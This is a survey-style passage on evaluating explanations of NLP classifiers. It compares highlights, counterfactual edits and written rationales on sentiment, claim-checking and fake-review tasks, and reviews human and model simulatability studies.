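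The sentiment items were short sentences from SST, some of which were also translated into Danish and Italian. The fact-checking items were 104 claims from Climate-Fever, a dataset of real claims about climate change. Each claim came with five statements that a program had retrieved from Wikipedia, and three annotators marked which words in the statements supported or contradicted the claim. A third task was to detect signs of forced labor in news articles.

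| | English sentiment | Forced labor | Climate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words and punctuation marks | 21 | 945 | 200 |
| Macro-F1 of the models' labels | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.25 to 0.79 | 0.24 to 0.45 |
| Agreement between model's and people's marked words (Cohen's kappa) | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Annotators agreed with one another at only 0.36 on the climate claims, which makes it hard for a model to match them closely and seems to explain part of the large gap between sentiment and climate claims. The best model, Gemma3, reached 0.24, not far below the human figure. One claim that leaves room for disagreement says that the polar bear population has been growing, without saying where or since when, and some of the retrieved statements cover particular periods or mention only "bears".

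The procedure also differed between tasks. For sentiment, a model chose its words only after labelling the sentence correctly. For climate claims, it first marked words in the five statements, labelling each one as supporting or contradicting the claim, and then gave an overall verdict. Brandl and Eberle checked properties such as vocabulary and sentence structure and concluded that the difficulty of the task best explains the low agreement. That seems likely, though the design can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having to choose between supporting and contradicting for each word.

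To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the chosen words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. On the sentiment and forced-labor tasks, masking the words a model chose had at least as much effect as masking the words people marked, especially when up to a tenth of the text was masked. Standard methods that compute each word's influence from the model's internals often did worse, partly because they gave high scores to formatting markers.

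This comparison somewhat favored the self-chosen words. A model gives an unranked list of words, so the researchers ranked the words by their effect when masked, and did the same with the human markings. The standard methods relied on their own rankings. When the researchers masked the self-chosen words in random order, the effect was smaller. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further, arguing that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations at all, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to how it reached that answer.

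Brandl and Eberle left the climate claims out of the faithfulness test because there is no settled way to apply the standard methods to a set of separate statements. Their study shows that the evidence models mark matches the evidence people mark less closely for claims than for sentiment, but it doesn't test whether the models' marks are also less faithful for claims.

### Cases that cross the line

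In some reviews and claims, the evidence isn't where the task would suggest. In the sarcastic review "Great, two more hours of my life I'll never get back", the evidence is the clash between "Great" and the rest, so a highlight on "Great" alone would mislead. If someone writes only "What a masterpiece" and gives the film one star, only the star rating contains the evidence, and the review would be labeled negative in a dataset that takes its labels from ratings.

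Like a claim, a review may need a fact from outside its text. "The finest acting since *Plan 9 from Outer Space*" sounds like praise to anyone who doesn't know that the film is known as one of the worst ever made. Marking the film's title doesn't help a reader who lacks that fact, but a written rationale could supply it.

Conversely, some claims need no outside evidence. The claim "Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was the only one she ever won" contradicts itself, and marking the words "second" and "only" is enough to show why. Schuster and colleagues also accept that common sense can settle some claims without a document.

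Claims can also go out of date. "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won the tournament in July 2019. Her win changed the correct label without changing the wording, so a highlight within the claim can't explain the change. In FEVER's training data, claims containing "failed to" are labelled "refuted" 88% of the time. A model relying on that cue would have called the claim false both before her win, when that was wrong, and after it, when that was right, and would have given the same explanation each time. A review doesn't go out of date in this way, because its label records what the writer thought at the time.

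These cases suggest sorting test items by whether a reader could label them from the text alone, rather than by task. A study could then compare self-contained claims with ordinary ones, or plain reviews with ones that rely on allusion, while asking readers the same question.

### Which explanations fit which task

Highlighting single words is reasonable for most reviews, provided the highlights include words on both sides when the opinion is mixed. Marking only "laughed" hides the complaints that the model had to weigh against it. A counterfactual edit also works well, because a reader can immediately see why replacing "laughed" with "yawned" should matter. A written rationale often just restates the opinion, although it helps with sarcasm and allusions.

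For claims, an explanation has to connect two texts. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, had people mark such connections and developed a way to extract them from a model by grouping words that interact strongly. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases as explanations, using FEVER and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained small models to predict another model's label with the help of each kind of explanation. Phrase pairs helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points of F1.

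Deleting the words in phrase pairs, however, changed the model's prediction less often than deleting the same number of individually chosen words, probably because a readable phrase includes words the model didn't need. The models being explained were BERT and BART, which are old and small, and the readers of the explanations were also models. The comparison didn't include a task with only one text, such as sentiment classification, so it supports using phrase pairs for claims but doesn't show that single words are better for reviews.

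An experiment that Sun describes, in which models wrote rationales with highlights as cues, is evidence that the best format depends on the task. Highlighting pairs of words or phrases made the rationales more faithful than highlighting single words when the models had to relate two sentences, but single words worked best when they had to pick the more sensible of two statements.

A short highlight may explain a "false" verdict much better than a "true" one, because a single conflict, such as "physics" against "Chemistry", is enough to show that a claim is false. To show that a claim is true, an explanation has to cover every part of it. *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) gives this requirement as a likely reason why its system labelled too many claims false.

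When the model has several documents, a reader may want to know which one it used, or whether it answered from memory. Highlights are unreliable for this purpose. Sun reports that common gradient-based methods were poor at identifying the passage an answer came from, and that the passage's position and the length of the text affected every method tested.

A written rationale can name the document, and a model can also write the rationale around pairs of phrases taken from the claim and the evidence. Sun tested two ways of doing this for explanations of a fact-checking model's uncertainty. The explanations that stayed closer to the extracted phrases were more faithful, but people rated the looser ones more helpful, perhaps because the phrases alone left out context they needed.

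## What readers already know about the task and the model

How much an explanation adds depends on what the reader already knew about the task and the model. Almost any adult can tell that "I laughed all the way home" is praise, even without highlighted words, but far fewer people know which Nobel Prizes Marie Curie won.

### Emulation and discovery

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, distinguish two kinds of task for a model. In an emulation task, developers train the model to reproduce a judgment that people already make well, such as naming the object in a photograph. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a defendant released on bail will commit another crime, the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and a model trained on past cases may find patterns that people have missed.

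People rarely need help with individual items in an emulation task, so explanations mainly help developers find a model's faults before they automate the work. In a discovery task, an explanation might teach people something about the task itself.

Their example of discovery is spotting fake hotel reviews. The dataset contains 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fakes, which paid workers wrote by imagining a stay. Although anyone can read these reviews, hardly anyone can tell which are fake. An earlier study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), had groups of 80 people judge 20 reviews each, with varying help from a simple word-counting model that was right 87% of the time.

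| What people saw with the review | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The model was much more accurate than the readers, so anything that made them follow it more often would raise their accuracy. Even highlights on random words had this effect. People accepted the model's label 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Highlights without the label helped only slightly. Much of the gain in accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5% therefore probably came from readers trusting the model more, rather than from their understanding better what fake reviews look like.

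Highlights are hard to use on this task because the words that distinguish fake reviews from real ones look arbitrary. "Chicago" strongly suggests a fake, apparently because someone inventing a stay names the city, while a real guest mentions a street or the river. Lai, Liu and Tan tried to teach people such patterns before the test, in three experiments with 480 participants each.

The first experiment compared no training with five tutorials. One gave rules taken from scientific papers, three showed ten example reviews with highlighted words, and one combined rules and examples. People then judged 20 reviews without help. Those who had a tutorial got about 60% right, but only the rules and the randomly chosen examples led to a statistically reliable improvement over no training. Even so, 73.8% of the people who had a tutorial called it useful, including 90% of those who had both rules and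 examples.

In the second experiment, everyone had the combined tutorial and most people had help during the test. Highlights in a single color made no reliable difference. Highlights in green for "genuine" and red for "deceptive" raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding the model's label didn't reliably raise it further. The colors may have revealed the model's label, since a reader could choose whichever color appeared more. Of the 320 people who had green and red highlights, 26 beat the model on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment.

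The third experiment compared highlights from the word-counting model with highlights from BERT. BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%), but people did better with the word-counting model's highlights. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily produce more useful explanations, even when people have a lot to learn from it.

Interviews with 16 students suggest why the training achieved so little. All 12 who had studied example reviews were confused about why the model treated particular words as signs of a genuine or deceptive review, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, had four language models propose the missing reasons, such as that fake reviews rely on prominent place and brand names. Nobody can look up the correct reasons, as one could look up Curie's prizes, so the researchers tested the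 proposals by giving them back to the models. Accuracy was between 55% and 67% without the proposals and rose by two to five percentage points with them. These were fairly small 2025 models, and stronger ones may do better.

The patterns may also apply only to fake reviews that people write. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people and language models both struggled to recognize AI-written fake reviews and seemed to rely on different cues.

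### Where sentiment and claim checking fall

Sentiment classification is close to the emulation end. The label is roughly what readers would say, and most people give the correct one without help. The match isn't perfect, partly because some datasets take the label from the reviewer's star rating rather than from readers, as *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes of IMDb.

Claim checking doesn't fit neatly at either end. It resembles discovery because whether Curie won two physics prizes doesn't depend on what people think. But a reader who sees the prize record can work out the verdict herself, much as she can with a review, without learning a subtle pattern from the model.

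The correct answer for a hotel review depends only on its text, which the reader has, but she doesn't know the rule that determines the answer. The correct answer for a claim also depends on facts outside the text. Here she mostly knows the rule but may lack the relevant facts. A single scale from emulation to discovery can't represent the difference between lacking a rule and lacking facts.

The scale does capture differences between readers. Lai and colleagues point out that a model that emulates experts can still teach novices something. A historian of science needs no more help with the Curie claim than with a film review. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of studies in which people make decisions with AI help, treats required expertise, risk and subjectivity as separate properties of a task.

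People don't always know the rule for labeling claims either. FEVER's annotators needed an instruction on how to label "Shakira is Canadian". A model can also find hidden patterns in claims, such as the link between "did not" and false claims in FEVER. That link resembles the one for "Chicago" in the hotel reviews, but a reader who relied on it would get worse at checking claims outside FEVER.

### The correct rule, the model's rule and the errors

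Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, built a framework around what the reader already knows. It has three parts:

- the rule for the correct answer, $f$, which assigns each input its correct label;
- the rule the model follows, $g$, which assigns each input the model's label;
- the model's errors, $z(x) = \mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq g(x)]$, which is 1 where the two rules disagree and 0 elsewhere.

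A reader has her own version of each part, which may be wrong. Simulatability measures how well her version of $g$ matches the real one, and decision accuracy does the same for $f$. Over-reliance means that she failed to spot an error. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments with people and found that every quantitative measure of understanding, leaving out subjective ratings, fit under one of the three parts.

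When a task has only two possible answers, a reader who knows any two of three things can work out the third: the correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is right. A reader who knows that a review is positive and sees that the model labeled it negative already knows the model is wrong, and an explanation can't make that any clearer. When the model labels a hotel review "deceptive", the reader knows the model's answer but doesn't know the correct answer or whether the model has made an error.

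If the researcher hides the model's label, an explanation can help on both tasks, because it carries information about $g$, as the highlight on "laughed" does.

### Do explanations need a knowledgeable reader?

The central argument of the framework concerns readers who can see the model's label. It has four premises:

1. The reader sees the input and the model's label.
2. The explanation comes from the model alone.
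3. The label is already the best answer that anyone could get out of the model for this input.
4. The reader has no knowledge of the task.

Therefore, the explanation can't help the reader find the correct answer or recognize an error any better than the label alone does. So on a discovery task, a person and a model can't achieve complementary performance, where the two together do better than either does alone, unless the person brings some knowledge of her own.

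Chen and colleagues illustrate the role of task knowledge with an alien who sorts texts by topic but knows no human language. If the model highlights "basketball" and labels a text "sports", the alien learns that the model links this string of symbols to that label. But it doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell when the link leads to a wrong label.

Readers can bring two kinds of knowledge to an explanation. They may know which information is relevant, and so distrust a bail prediction that relies on race. They may also know whether a piece of information should raise or lower a prediction, and so distrust a model that treats more education as a sign of a higher risk of reoffending. Over time, explanations may also add to what readers know. For example, a reader might work out why people who write fake hotel reviews use the word "Chicago".

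These premises strongly support the conclusion about correct answers, because a reader with nothing to add should copy the label if it is the best the model can offer. The conclusion about errors is too strong. A model might report its confidence and be right 95% of the time when it reports 95%, and 55% of the time when it reports 55%. The alien should still copy every label, but if it understands the numbers, it can tell which labels are more likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues count confidence scores as explanations in their review of experiments, so the argument also needs the premise that the explanation doesn't reveal how unsure the model is.

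Premise 2 often fails in claim checking. From a rationale based on a retrieved page, a reader can learn that Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which is a fact about the world and not just about the model. She still needs enough knowledge to understand the sentence and compare it with the claim, but she doesn't need to have known anything about Curie.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues had 26 people think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified short biographies with an AI's help. Scores for each feature's importance didn't improve decisions and increased over-reliance. When people saw two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's label and the correct label for each, they and the AI did better together than either did alone. This doesn't contradict the argument, because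 the correct labels come from outside the model.

Participants in that study overrode the AI for three reasons. Some already had a firm view of the answer, some saw that the explanation relied on the wrong features, and some knew of a general limitation of AI that made the prediction doubtful. The last reason doesn't require knowledge of the task, so premise 4 should also rule out knowledge of how models tend to fail. The sample was small, and most participants had used machine learning often or considered themselves experts.

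Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that knowledge is necessary. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that combining people's knowledge with explanations rarely produces complementary performance in practice.

### An experiment with hidden features

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment to see how knowledge changes people's response to an AI. They asked 242 people to predict whether the person in each of eight profiles earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave an age and a level of education, along with a scripted AI's prediction and the feature it supposedly relied on. For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B" and the values with numbers, so that these participants couldn't use their ordinary beliefs about income.

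People who saw the disguised features agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real ones. The design made some gap likely, because half of the AI's predictions contradicted the common belief that education raises income, and only people who saw the education level could object. However, the paper's appendix lists agreement rates for the disguised group that average about 45%, which would reverse the result. The comparison is weak evidence until someone resolves that conflict.

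A second comparison better isolates the effect of the explanation. It covers the 70 participants who saw the real features and believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more. When the AI's prediction fitted the person's education, participants agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation cited education and 83.57% if it cited age. Only the explanation changed, so its fit with participants' beliefs made a difference of about seven points. The prediction itself mattered far more. When it went against the person's education, agreement fell to 22.14% if the explanation cited education and 25.00% if it cited age.

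The experiment shows that people judge an explanation partly by whether it matches what they already believe, which helps them only if their beliefs are right. It measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether anyone made better decisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly test their theorems.

### When knowing the task misleads the reader

People who know how to read reviews can still be wrong about which words a sentiment model treats as favorable, as *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* shows. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained simple word-counting classifiers on Amazon reviews from five product categories, using five-star reviews as positive and one-star reviews as negative. The classifiers worked well, with F1 scores of at least 0.90, but they treated "problems" as a sign of a positive review, because satisfied customers write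 phrases such as "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" was a sign of a negative review, because people tend to mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

Such words are a hard case for the framework. Suppose a reader sees a correct positive label with "problems" highlighted, and the word really is good evidence for that label in these reviews. From her knowledge of English, she expects the word to indicate a negative review, so the check that should help her catch errors may lead her to conclude that the model is wrong.

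Qu and colleagues showed each of 300 people four such words and asked whether each was a sign of positive or negative reviews. They also asked people to list situations in which reviewers would use the word that way, and to say whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence. There were six conditions, with 50 people in each:

| Condition | What people could consult |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
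| Examples | 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word |
| Patterns | Common phrases containing the word, such as "no more problems", with sample reviews |
| Distribution | A pie chart of how often the word appears in positive and negative reviews |
| Examples and distribution | Both tools |
| Patterns and distribution | Both tools |

Without a tool, people chose the right direction 50% of the time. In 25% of cases, they chose the right direction and also agreed that the AI should rely on the word. Guessing would produce the same figures. Every tool and combination of tools, except the examples alone, made people reliably better at choosing the direction.

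People learned from the pie chart what the model does, but not why. They gave more correct answers and took no longer to judge the words, but they weren't reliably better at listing valid situations than people with no tool. They also didn't rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. People who saw only examples were better at listing situations, but no better at choosing the direction. The two combinations worked best overall, improving both the answers and the ratings, although none of the tools made people more confident.

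The baseline result doesn't show that people's knowledge usually misleads them. If it had misled them on every word, they would have scored well below 50%. The researchers mixed words that seem to point the wrong way with words that seem neutral, so the average doesn't show how often people were misled and how often they had no idea. The correct answer about strong evidence was also always "yes", which favored people willing to accept whatever the AI did.

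A more important limit is that people judged words on their own, whereas someone reading a full review sees "no problems" and understands it at once. A modern language model also reads words in context, so "problems" probably wouldn't puzzle anyone in the same way. Still, the study shows that someone can know the correct rule for reviews without knowing the model's rule, even when the two nearly always give the same label. For example, "minutes" was a sign of a positive review for car products, where it often described a quick installation, but of a negative review for pet products, where it often described how soon something broke.

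### What an explanation has to supply

Readers can already tell whether most reviews are positive or negative, so an explanation is most useful where the model uses a word differently than the reader would. Learning that the model counts "laughed" in favor of a comedy tells her little, because she would do the same. She would learn much more if the model still counted "laughed" in favor when the review says that nobody in the cinema laughed. To correct her idea of the model, the explanation has to include such cases, and for a word such as "problems" it also has to show the phrases that make the association sensible. Some reviews also require a fact the reader may not know, such as the reputation of *Plan 9 from Outer Space*.

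When a model checks a claim, the explanation usually has to supply the missing fact first. If the reader only wants to know whether Curie won two physics prizes, the record of her chemistry prize is enough. To predict the model's verdict on the next claim, the reader also needs to know what would make the model go against the evidence, because it may have responded to the wording without using the record at all. For example, it might tend to call a claim false whenever the claim contains "did not".

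## Whether explanations help people predict the model

A reader who does the task well can usually predict an accurate model's answers by giving her own, so a high simulatability score doesn't show that she understands the model. A higher score after she sees an explanation doesn't show this either, since the explanation may only have helped her with the task.

### Agreement without understanding

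Suppose the model is right with probability $a$ and the reader with probability $h$, and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ah + (1-a)(1-h) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who labels easy reviews with 95% accuracy will agree with it 86% of the time. A reader who judges claims without evidence and is right 60% of the time will agree with it 58% of the time. The 28-point gap comes entirely from how well each reader does the task. If an explanation gave the second reader the facts she lacked, her agreement with the model could rise from 58% to 86% without her learning anything about it.

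One remedy is to pick the items so that the model is right on exactly half of them. Then $a - \tfrac{1}{2}$ in the second form of the formula is zero, and a reader who just does the task scores 50% however good she is at it.

This holds only if the reader is equally accurate on the items the model gets right and the items it gets wrong. Often she isn't, because some items are hard for everyone. A sarcastic review may fool both her and the model. Write $h_R$ for her accuracy where the model is right and $h_W$ for her accuracy where it is wrong. On a balanced set of items, her rate of agreement is then

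$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_R - h_W).$$

When a two-label test has equal numbers of items the model got right and wrong, a reader can score above 50% by doing the task herself and assuming the model gave the same answers. If she is right on 95% of the items the model got right and 75% of those it got wrong, she scores 60% with no insight into the model. Mislabeled items also raise her score. If a dataset labels a favorable review as negative, a model that calls it positive is marked wrong, but a sensible reader would call it positive too and so predict the model's answer. A collection of the model's errors will include many such reviews. If the model instead fails mainly on items that people find easy, a reader who just does the task scores below 50%.

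### Four controls

Hase and Bansal used four controls to separate the effect of an explanation from everything else that could raise a reader's score.

The study's design prevented label leakage by never having people predict the model's label for a text whose explanation they could see. Otherwise the test could be trivial, because an explanation can reveal the label. The LIME explanations in the study, for instance, listed the model's predicted output next to the word weights. Highlighted words alone can also reveal the label. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes a "Trojan" explanation that marks the first word of a text if the label is negative and the second word if it is positive. A reader who worked out the code would predict every label without knowing why the model chose it.

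The second control is a baseline in which people see the same examples without explanations. In the forward test, people first studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's labels, and then predicted the model's labels for 16 or 32 new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new items again. The change between the two rounds estimates the effect of the explanations. This estimate may be slightly too high, because people had also seen the examples twice by the second round.

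The third control is the balancing described above. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct positives, correct negatives, false positives and false negatives. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's label and half didn't, so always predicting "no change" would score 50%.

Finally, people had to make a prediction for every item. Some explanations apply to very few texts. For example, a method called Anchor looks for words that almost guarantee a label, and for one review it gave only the word "bittersweet". If people could skip items, they could answer only when a review contained such a word, and a rule that covers hardly any reviews would look excellent.

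Researchers can also adjust for leakage afterwards. A measure called leakage-adjusted simulatability uses a program to sort explanations by whether the label can be guessed from them alone. It then averages the benefit over the two groups. Pruthi and colleagues object that the measure is undefined if every explanation leaks. If all but one leak, half of the score depends on a single explanation. They prefer to withhold explanations at test time, as Hase and Bansal did in the forward test.

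*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why these controls matter, because it lacked most of them. People classified 20 beer reviews, then predicted a model's labels for the same reviews with the help of explanations. Each explanation grouped highlighted phrases into themes and showed how strongly each theme counted toward each label. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.3%, but the first figure measured how well people classified the reviews, not how well they predicted the model. The model was also right on 80% to 90% of the reviews, and readers could work out its label by checking which label the themes counted toward most. The result shows that people can read the model's output from this kind of explanation, but not that they could predict its label for a new review.

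### Movie reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with the movie-review classifier. Others worked with a model that predicts from a table of personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the review model with 62.7% accuracy and the income model with 70.7%. The changes after explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

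| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for five words or details | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly guarantees the label | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Prototype: a similar example | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Decision boundary: step-by-step edits that change the label | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| Composite: all four together | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

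No method reliably helped people predict the model on reviews, and only LIME did on income records. The LIME result has a p-value of 0.014, but if none of the methods worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result that strong about 13% of the time.

The intervals are also wide. LIME's effect on reviews could plausibly range from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so the study doesn't show that highlights are useless for sentiment, or even that they help less there than on income records. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that every income record has the same few fields. Someone who learns that the model gives education a large weight can use this on the next record, whereas learning the weight for "bittersweet" helps only with other reviews that contain the word.

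The figures in the table combine forward and counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal also split the results by type of test, combining reviews with income records. Similar examples raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests and lowered it by 2.6 points in forward tests. They suggest that similar examples may help only when people can see them next to the text they are judging. In the forward test, people couldn't look back at the examples, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned.

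An explanation may help people predict the model's label for an edited review when the words it highlights remain in the text. In one test item, the editing program changed the "funny moment or two" review to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which the model still labeled positive. Three of six predictions were right before people saw a LIME explanation or a similar example, and five of six were right afterwards. The program had kept "funny" and "moment", the two words LIME marked as favorable, and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", which has a similar meaning.

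The other review was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The program changed it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model's label changed from positive to negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right, and no explanation improved on the baseline. Anchor's rule depended on "bittersweet", which the program had removed. LIME gave tiny weights to five words, including the three that turned out to matter most, so its explanation didn't suggest that changing them would flip the label. An explanation can correctly identify what was enough to produce a label without showing which changes would reverse it.

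### More practice, and a chance to edit

Perhaps 16 examples are too few to learn from. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers 60 movie reviews each. Forty came with highlights, and the workers had to predict a BERT model's labels for the other 20, which had none. The model normally labeled 93.5% of reviews correctly, so the researchers chose a set in which it had mislabeled half.

The workers' accuracy was 68% after LIME highlights, 69% after highlights based on attention (the weights that a model like BERT gives to words as it processes a text), and 75% after highlights on random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about ten people in each group. The study had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether informative or random highlights are better than none. All three groups scored well above 50%. The workers may have learned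 something from seeing 40 of the model's labels, or the same reviews may have been hard for both them and the model. Collecting the workers' own labels for the 20 reviews would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

Pruthi and colleagues also replaced the people with "student" models, which they trained to copy the BERT model's labels. The students had the highlights during training but not during the test. After 1,000 reviews, one student matched the BERT model 91.5% of the time without highlights, 91.3% with LIME and 93.9% with attention. Highlights that merely encoded the label, like the Trojan ones, reduced its score to 82.8%, so withholding highlights during the test stopped them from raising the score by giving away the label.

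These results suggest that attention highlights contain some information about the model, but that people can't learn it from 40 reviews. They don't show that people would learn it from 1,000, because a program can force a student model, but not a person, to give weight to the highlighted words. Some of the benefit may also not come from information about the model. With 4,000 reviews, an older type of student model improved from 71.1% to 75.8% when the highlights were random.

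The methods also mark different words as important. When each method marked a tenth of the words in a review, LIME and attention shared only 15% of their marked words, compared with 10% for random marking. A reader would therefore learn quite different things about the model from the two sets of highlights.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 participants worked with models that label hotel reviews genuine or fake, the discovery task described earlier. For each review, participants first guessed the model's label. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in its label or changed it, and they saw the model's new output after every edit. They couldn't change the review's opinion of the hotel, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but couldn't add that the staff were unfriendly. Highlights appeared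 on 20 practice reviews but not on 10 test reviews. A test review followed every two practice reviews so that participants had less to remember.

| Help during practice with the BERT model | Correct predictions | Test reviews whose label people changed |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients, another highlighting method | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simple copy of the model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
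| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation reliably improved predictions, although the average participant tried about 225 versions of the reviews. People can tell real hotel reviews from fake ones about 60% of the time, and BERT was right 89.8% of the time. If the reviews in the study were typical, the agreement formula implies that someone who judged only whether each review was fake, without trying to predict BERT, would agree with it 58% of the time. Participants who saw no highlights agreed with BERT 57.1% of the time, so there is little sign that they were predicting the model.

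But the last group had learned something about BERT. The cue words came from a simple word-counting model that Arora and colleagues had trained to copy BERT, and it matched BERT's label on 88.2% of new reviews. People who had seen these words changed BERT's label two and a half times as often as people who had seen no highlights, even though the words were no longer on the screen. A person who knows a few words that push the model in one direction can change a label, but predicting one requires judging how all the words in the review add up. Simulatability can therefore miss useful knowledge of the model.

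The editing test could also work well for sentiment if people had to keep the opinion the same. They couldn't use their knowledge of English to turn praise into complaint, so they would have to know the model's quirks, such as its treatment of "problems" as a favorable word.

### Written self-explanations

Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4 tested written rationales instead of highlights. It used StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", that require facts the question doesn't mention. Accuracy rose by only two points, while confidence rose sharply.

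People saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, once without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The instructions told them to predict the answer, not give their own opinion. There were 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each. Accuracy was two percentage points higher with the explanation, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

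The results depended heavily on how the researchers produced the follow-ups. When they added background facts to the original question, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When they overturned one of its assumptions, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, both worse than a coin flip. With follow-ups written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%. Each percentage is based on only 100 predictions, so the changes are much less certain than the differences between kinds of follow-up.

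Participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, but they could also mislead. One participant read that carrying mail is less dangerous than some other jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction. GPT-4's next answer didn't depend on the detail she had relied on.

Hase and Bansal, Pruthi and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues all tested their text explanations on reviews, so Hong and Roth's study is better evidence about claims than theirs. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" can easily be rewritten as the claim "Aristotle used a laptop", and the evidence lies outside the text either way. But the two tasks differ in ways that could affect the result:

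- A StrategyQA question usually requires several facts and a step of reasoning that connects them, while most FEVER claims depend on a single sentence. A rationale has more to contribute when the reader would otherwise have to find the steps herself.
- GPT-4 answered from memory. A fact-checking model often has a document, and then the reader also has to predict how it will use that document.
- Some follow-ups were hypothetical, such as whether a French president would visit Berlin if France had no king. Nobody can look up the answer in a record, as one can with Curie's prizes.
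- A claim asserts something, and its wording can influence the model, as "did not" does in FEVER. A question asserts nothing, so a reader has no such habit to discover.

A study of people predicting verdicts on claims could therefore find a larger or a smaller effect than Hong and Roth did.

### Language models in place of readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a simulator, a language model that predicts another model's output in place of a human reader. Hong and Roth gave their test to two simulators as well as to people. Explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two for people. Some of this gain may have arisen because the simulators, unlike the people, could decline to guess. Before seeing explanations, the weaker one was right on only 40.5% of the follow-ups with added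 facts, and explanations probably made it decline less often.

Even so, the simulators were poor substitutes for these readers. On the items that people had judged, a simulator made the same yes/no prediction as the person about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, looked into what simulators do with explanations. Their test has three steps:

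1. The simulator gets a description of the task and, in most versions, 20 example texts with the labels that a classifier gave them.
2. In some versions, it also gets explanations, such as highlighted words, written rationales or lists of themes the classifier has learned.
3. It predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts that have no explanations.

The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half, and repeated the test with 50 different selections. The difference between scores with and without explanations is supposed to measure how useful the explanations are.

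For three of the four simulators, lists of themes usually raised the score by only one to three points, and written rationales didn't reliably raise it. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. On IMDb movie reviews, the simulators seem to have judged the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. With only the task description, every simulator gave the correct sentiment label more than 90% of the time. But across all versions of the test, they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected under the agreement formula if they ignored the classifier and labeled the reviews themselves.

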